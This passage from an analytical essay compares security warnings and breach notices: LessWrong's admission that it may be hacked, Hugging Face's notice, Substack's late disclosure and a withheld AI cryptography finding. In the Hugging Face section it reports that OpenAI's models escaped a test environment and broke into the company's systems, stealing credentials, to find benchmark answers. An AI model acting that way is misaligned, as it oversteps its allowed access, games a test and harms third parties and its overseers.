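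| What is unknown? | Whether the list is complete | Whether customers' data was involved; which AI model the attacker used | How the intruder got in | Algorithms, methods and dates, all withheld |

None of the four gave both a probability and a time period for the same event. Users need both to apply the storage rule, which compares the chance of a leak with the benefit of keeping something online.

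### LessWrong's warning

The administrator, whom a colleague calls Robert, wrote the day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found large numbers of unknown security flaws. He explained that a small team runs the site much like a young startup and often favours speed over security where a large organisation would not. The team treats some data as private in a social sense, he wrote, but is not "in the business of securely storing sensitive information". He asked members not to put highly sensitive information in drafts or private messages, and said that anyone who had ever sent a password, a cryptocurrency key or a paid AI service's access key that way should replace it at once.

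Like the most effective browser warnings, this advice came before the harm, and members can follow it mostly by not doing something. But it appeared only once, in a post, and a member who joined in June had no particular reason to find it. A line beside the box where members type private messages would reach all of them as they decide what to send.

His list of what a breach could expose is more informative than the breach letters described in the previous section, and it came before any such breach. It includes email addresses and hashed passwords, as well as data members may not know the site keeps, such as deleted comments, earlier drafts of published posts, every vote they have cast, the pages they have read and their conversations with the site's chatbots. Robert added that he had probably missed a few things. The site's code is public, so members can check the list themselves or have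 an AI model do it. That meets O'Neill's last requirement, which no privacy policy in the earlier studies met.

The list did not mention old copies of the database. When a member asked about backups in the replies, a staff member said the team had no copy of the private content on a machine cut off from the internet, but he was sure he had old copies of the database in some cloud drive or on an old laptop. Each copy is another place a thief could steal the data from, and deleting a message from the live site would not remove it from those copies.

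Robert gave several reasons why he thought a public dump was unlikely. LessWrong holds little that criminals usually want, so he expected thieves to scan the database automatically for passwords and keys and ignore the rest. From what he could find, probably well under half of stolen datasets circulate publicly in any meaningful way, and many of those are for sale, which deters a casual enemy. Big files also tend to disappear, because storing them costs money and hosting sites take them down on request. He noted that these reasons depended on current conditions.

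They are good reasons to doubt that strangers will be able to browse everyone's messages. They have little bearing on a thief who has a model read the messages, as in the Enron experiment, and never publishes them. Robert made the same point later in his post. He wrote that language models could make it worth extracting value from data that was once too bulky to bother with, and that blackmail at scale would not shock him. Members also disputed that the site was a minor target. Many AI researchers write there, and one member pointed out that their drafts and messages could be worth a lot to someone interested in AI.

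### The refusal to delete

Robert answered no to the question "Can I delete my data?" He wrote that nearly all the data serves some function on the site, and that reliable deletion would take many engineer-months because it would have to reach the backups too. He thought that most requests prompted by fear of a breach would be mistakes, that deletion often burdens other people, and that archives have already copied most public posts. He said the team might make an exception for long-standing members with a compelling case, deleting their private messages after giving the other people in the conversations time to save them.

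A member who knows this should judge each message differently. Suppose a leaked message would do $100 of harm, and the yearly risk of a leak is 2%. If she could delete the message after a year, sending it would have an expected cost of $2. If it stays for ten years and a leak would do as much harm at the end as at the start, the expected cost is about $18. An honest refusal is therefore useful to her, since a vague promise to keep data "as long as necessary" would leave her unsure which figure applies.

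Replies split over whether the refusal was reasonable. One member had found that someone had apparently already written code for GDPR-compliant deletion and that the team had accepted it, but users had no way to use it. He added that the GDPR doesn't require instant removal from backups as long as old copies eventually drop out, and that the team could remove personal details and leave the rest of the database intact. Others defended keeping everything. One valued being able to search old conversations. Another had dozens of links to LessWrong saved on his computer, some to pages from the site's earliest years, and urged the team not to grant deletion requests routinely. His argument holds for public posts but not for private messages, which nobody else can link to.

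### Gwern's proposal and the figure of 5%

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and long-standing member, called the post too complacent. He proposed that the site email everyone who had private messages a copy of them and, within a month, delete all messages from before 2026. After that, it would delete any messages that had been inactive for a year. His two main reasons were that leaks are irreversible and that members who are obscure now may later hold important jobs or large amounts of cryptocurrency.

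A staff member objected that he would be very sad to return to a site after a year or two and find his messages gone. He expects online services to keep his data and avoids those that don't. Gwern replied that this was why he wanted to attach a copy of the messages. He added that the other person in each conversation would probably also rather lose a message than see it published. He thought the copies would be safest in members' mailboxes, because the big email companies defend themselves far better than LessWrong can.

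That is probably right for most members, though not for one with an old mailbox and a reused password. The proposal would also reduce what a thief could get from a single break-in. A thief who breaks into LessWrong's database gets every conversation at once. If the only copies were in members' mailboxes, he would have to break into thousands of mailboxes one at a time, each holding only one member's conversations. In the threshold model, that makes the site less worth attacking even if its defences don't improve.

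The staff member conceded that the attached copy made the idea less burdensome, but still found it too annoying. He put the chance of "anything like" his messages reaching the world below 5% in almost any future he could imagine. Gwern asked how it could be so low when thieves had already broken into one of the site's accounts to use its AI services. The staff member answered that he had meant only the chance that someone would hack the site and then broadcast everyone's messages, which would be legally risky and not very juicy. Theft of passwords and keys seemed more likely to him.

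Both positions can be correct because they concern different events. Suppose the site has a 10% chance of a breach each year, which is 41% over five years. If one breach in ten ends with the messages made public, the five-year chance of that is about 4%. If thieves privately read and exploit messages in three breaches out of ten, the five-year chance of that is about 12%. A member who fears blackmail needs the second number, which nobody in the discussion estimated. The 5% figure also covered no specific period, only "any future".

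Another member suggested a compromise in which LessWrong would quickly adopt Gwern's plan if other platforms suffered leaks of private messages, or if the chance of a leak came to look well above 5%. The staff member thought something like that was pretty reasonable. Its weakness is that the risk would stay unreduced until LessWrong acted. If the other platform took four months to discover and announce its leak, as Substack did, and members then had a month to save their messages, LessWrong would run the full risk for five months, which is about 4% at 10% a year. The team also might not be able to act quickly, since Robert estimated that reliable deletion would take many engineer-months.

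### A sceptic, and an earlier theft

A reader who had worked in information security doubted the premise. He wrote that Mythos was private, that Anthropic had an interest in hyping it, and that finding flaws in source code is a different task from attacking a live site. He said organisations usually get hacked in more ordinary ways, such as by installing a compromised update to a third-party component. He recommended limiting what each member of staff can access, protecting access keys and waiting about five days before installing new versions of third-party components, which he guessed would prevent 90% of such attacks.

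Staff replied that LessWrong's source code is public and that the latest models had found some vulnerabilities when staff ran them against it. The sceptic acknowledged that he hadn't known the code was public. His wider claim, that nobody can point a model at a web address and have it break in, has not held up, because the criminals in the autumn campaigns described earlier did roughly that with their agents. His practical advice did not depend on that claim and still holds.

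That exchange also showed members that the post had understated the team's efforts. Robert had written that the team had no immediate plans to change anything and that a dedicated audit was not yet cheap enough, but in the replies staff said the team was using AI models to search for flaws.

LessWrong had given its members an earlier notice in 2024, about the theft Gwern mentioned. An attacker had used an old key to the site's Amazon cloud account to generate millions of words of text from Claude models at LessWrong's expense. In the notice, the team said it did not know how the key had leaked and that most ways of getting it would also have exposed the database password. But the database held keys to other AI services, which the attacker could easily have found, and nobody appeared to have used them.

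This reasoning is more useful to readers than the usual statement that a company has no evidence of misuse. If the attacker was equally likely to have read the database or not, and an attacker who read it would have used the other keys 70% of the time, then the fact that the keys went unused lowers the chance that he read it from 50% to about 23%. Readers who think 70% is too high can substitute their own figure.

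The team was also optimistic because campaigns like this one were mostly automated, and the people running them had no economic reason to search one site by hand for anything valuable. Two years later, that reason is weaker because an AI agent can do the search for a few dollars.

Criminals ran cheap attacks at scale in the autumn of 2026, as Robert had predicted in general terms. The records from those months cover shops and payment firms, so they don't test what he wrote about his own site. One year at one site couldn't test it either, because with a yearly risk of 10%, about nine in ten such sites would get through the year untouched, even though their administrators were right to warn users.

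### Hugging Face: publishing before the facts were in

Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. An intruder had planted a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then stolen credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company said the intruder had accessed "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. It was still assessing whether partners' or customers' data was involved. It said it had closed the route the intruder used and would contact anyone affected.

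The company said it had "verified clean" the software it distributes to others, but for the public models and datasets it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. The second claim is weaker, and a developer who had downloaded a model that week could see that it was the one that applied to her. The company also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests, though the company didn't say so, that it had previously responded more slowly to a weekend attack.

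Some gaps closed within days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI added a few more facts the next day. The models had escaped a test environment and gone looking for the answers to a benchmark. Hugging Face had wrongly guessed that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards disabled or an unrestricted open one. According to the Reuters reporting that Forlini cites, OpenAI realised what had happened only after the notice appeared. This is a reason to publish early and mark what is still unknown, since someone elsewhere may have the missing information.

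The later account also made the harm clearer. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents had reached five customer datasets (apparently related to benchmark material), one database and some code repositories. Dubach also cautions that finding no unauthorised change in released software doesn't prove that the agents couldn't have made one.

The breach involved only five customer datasets, so most people who read the notice had little to fear. But the company's one sentence of advice, to replace access tokens and review recent account activity, went to everybody. If a million users had each spent five minutes on it, the total would have been about 83,000 hours. The advice was reasonable on 16 July, when nobody knew how far the intruder had got. By the end of the month, the company could have told most users they didn't need to follow it, which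 breach notices almost never do.

Reaching people was also difficult. The company posted the notice on its blog, where one reader asked in a comment whether readers could receive future ones. The 27 July report ran to 23 pages in Forlini's printout, far more than an ordinary user would read, but outside experts could check the short notice against it. A short notice for users together with a long report meets more of O'Neill's conditions than either document alone.

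### Substack: four months late

Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, emailed users about a data breach in early February 2026. On 3 February, the company had found evidence that someone had taken users' email addresses, phone numbers and other "internal metadata" the previous October. The data did not include passwords, card numbers or financial information. Best wrote that the company had no evidence of misuse and advised people to be careful with suspicious emails and texts.

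The notice came soon after the discovery but about four months after the theft. During those months, users didn't know that a stranger who texted them might have their name and number from a stolen list. The delay in noticing the theft is also evidence about the company's security. In the earlier example, the odds that a service with a breach is weak were 5 to 4. If intrusions that go unnoticed for months are twice as common at weak services, the odds become 10 to 4, or a 71% chance. Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days, but that intruder made thousands of noisy attempts, which are easier to spot than one quiet copy of a table.

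"Internal metadata" is the least helpful phrase in the notice. On a newsletter platform, it could mean the date an account was opened or a list of everything a person reads. For someone who subscribes to a newsletter about an illness, or who publishes under a false name, that difference determines whether the breach matters. A list like LessWrong's would have briefly made clear which it was. The notice's advice also didn't describe what a fraudster with this data would send. An example, such as a fake request to confirm a subscription payment, would help readers recognise such messages.

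### Withholding the name of the weakness

In the December statement, which was not about a breach, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They had told the US government and agreed with it on what to disclose and when. They did not say which algorithms were affected, how they found the weaknesses, or when. They wrote that the newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected, and that both companies would switch their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027 instead of several years later.

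Users had already had three days of alarm. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that on 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) contrasts this with a separate statement the same day from one of those agencies, the National Security Agency, which described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The two phrases don't strictly contradict each other, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but few readers would work that out. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

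Others filled the gap by assuming the worst. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, told followers on X to assume that the discoveries affected every system using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of encryption in question. *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, whose owners authorise payments with elliptic curves, then fell by as much as 14%, from about $59,300 to about $50,900. By early Saturday, 5 December, it was below $41,000.

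When the joint statement appeared later that day, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). If we crudely assume that bitcoin would be worth nothing if its encryption broke, the fall from $59,300 to $41,000 means that investors raised their estimate of the chance of a break by about 31 percentage points, and the brief rally means that they lowered it by about two. They had little reason to lower it further, because the companies did not say whether elliptic curves were affected. Other news was also pushing prices down that week, and BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) mentions expected interest rate rises. Bitcoin's price is a poor guide to how bank customers or email users felt,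 because bitcoin holders can sell in seconds and the network has no central management to order an upgrade.

The companies had a serious argument for saying so little. Researchers normally report a flaw to the maker and publish the details once it is fixed. Hugging Face could describe its intruder's route because it had closed it. But a flaw in the mathematics can be fixed only by replacing the encryption everywhere, which takes years, and until then thieves and governments could use a published method to break it. The companies also argued that testing models this way gives defenders a head start.

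This is a better reason to hide the method than to hide the name. Attackers can narrow down the name themselves, because the standards that officials want everyone to adopt replace a small group of older methods, and Prince named the two main families within hours. The companies also said that "American labs are not the only research labs," which is a reason not to stay silent for long, since secrecy protects people only until someone else makes the same discovery. Still, if the name were confirmed, a rival team would know which of several hard problems is worth spending a few million dollars of computing on. Outsiders can't judge how much that would help without knowing the method.

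An ordinary user could do almost nothing with the rest of the statement. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that "we and everyone else" could respond by taking the steps that the National Security Agency had laid out, but Matishak and Martin explain that the agency's guidance was aimed mainly at the government's most sensitive networks and their contractors. Without helping an attacker, the statement could have told people with online bank accounts that they had no such steps to take and didn't need to move money or change passwords. It could also have told them to keep their phones and browsers updated, since the replacement encryption will reach them that way.

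The statement also included no date for the next one. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days before they publish a flaw. The companies could have promised to name the algorithms by a certain month, or once a certain share of traffic had moved to the new standards, so that people would know how long the uncertainty would last. They could also have published a salted hash of their technical write-up. The hash would reveal nothing now, but anyone could later use it to confirm that the write-up existed on 5 December and contained what the companies claimed.

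Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, blames the lack of detail for the "increasingly dire speculation" online. Players in the number-guessing experiment described earlier made the opposite error, guessing too favourably when they saw a blank. They had no reason to be alarmed, whereas readers in December had just seen a government warning. People seem to interpret silence based on what they last heard, so an official who raises an alarm and then withholds the details will probably leave them more frightened than the facts warrant.

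The statement was partly meant to persuade. Its last paragraph defends testing models on encryption and quotes a famous cryptographer against slowing such research, at a time when, Johnson reports, some people wanted to restrict it. The companies also sell the models, and the discoveries advertise how powerful those models are. Neither fact makes the warning false, but both are reasons to give it less weight. *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) treats the episode as part of a pattern. If nothing visible follows from this warning, people may pay less attention to the next one, as phone users did with the permission screens.

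### What these cases leave open

None of these services had a comparison group. LessWrong's members thanked Robert for being forthright, but members who reply to a post about security care more about it than most, and their thanks don't show that anyone removed a password from an old message. The team could easily check this with a program that counts password-like strings in private messages before and after the post, without anyone reading the messages. The team could also run a fair experiment by showing a one-line security notice beside the message box to half the members.

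The organisations that made these statements are also an odd sample. LessWrong does not sell security and has unusually patient readers. A bank that told customers not to be surprised by a hack would face different consequences, and its lawyers would probably stop it from trying. Services that considered such a statement and decided against it leave no record, so these cases would not show whether candour had gone badly for most of them in private. The laboratory evidence that admitting uncertainty reduces trust only slightly came from news readers, who had nothing stored with the source.

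### Whether candour does harm

Admitting to modest defences can make a service more or less safe, depending on what it discloses and how its members respond. In the threshold example, an attempt on the hobby forum succeeds 8% of the time and yields $40, so it is worth $3.20. Suppose an honest post persuades attackers that their chance is 10%. If nothing else changes, they will value an attempt at $4, so an attack that costs $3.50 will now look profitable. But the post also asks members to remove whatever a thief would want. If they remove a quarter of it, close to the share of people who change a password after an alert, the yield falls to $30 and an attempt is worth $3, which makes the forum slightly safer than before. The post makes the forum less safe if members ignore the advice, or if it describes a particular flaw that the service hasn't fixed. LessWrong described its general habits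 and asked outsiders not to test its live systems without permission.

Attackers who use agents also need hints less, because at the prices in the September campaign, trying to break into a site costs less than reading what its administrators have written about it.

The complaint that a warning excuses poor security is harder to answer. A service can tell users not to rely on it, neglect its defences, and blame them afterwards. Herley's arithmetic helps to identify such cases. If 10,000 members each spent ten minutes clearing out old messages, they would use about 1,670 hours. If an engineer could build automatic deletion in four months, or about 650 hours, the warning would shift the work to users and more than double it, and most of them wouldn't do it anyway. Robert would reply that members want their old messages, so they would lose something they value if the service deleted them. That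 is a fair objection to deletion by default, but a weaker one to letting each member choose. The team did keep looking for flaws, which it would have had less reason to do if it were using the warning to excuse poor security.

Robert followed his title with "Or, for that matter, anything else", which could also make a reader fatalistic. She might conclude that since every service will be hacked, it doesn't matter which she uses. Many people in the Checkbook survey already gave that kind of reason for ignoring breach notices. One member of LessWrong predicted so many leaks that the public would stop caring. Another answered that leaked messages would remain a useful weapon, and the first then said only that people would care less. Even if leaks do become less embarrassing, a stolen identity or an emptied account does each victim as much harm when it has happened to everyone.

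Robert tried to counter this by suggesting protections against specific threats. For identity theft, he recommended a credit freeze. For ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, he suggested an online backup protected by login codes from an app on a different device. He admitted that he wasn't sure what to do about data breaches in general. He didn't compare LessWrong's security with that of other services, but members did. One recommended Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messenger, for sensitive conversations, and Gwern pointed out that the big email providers are far better defended than LessWrong. These comparisons help users choose where to send a message, which a general warning that the site may be hacked may not do.
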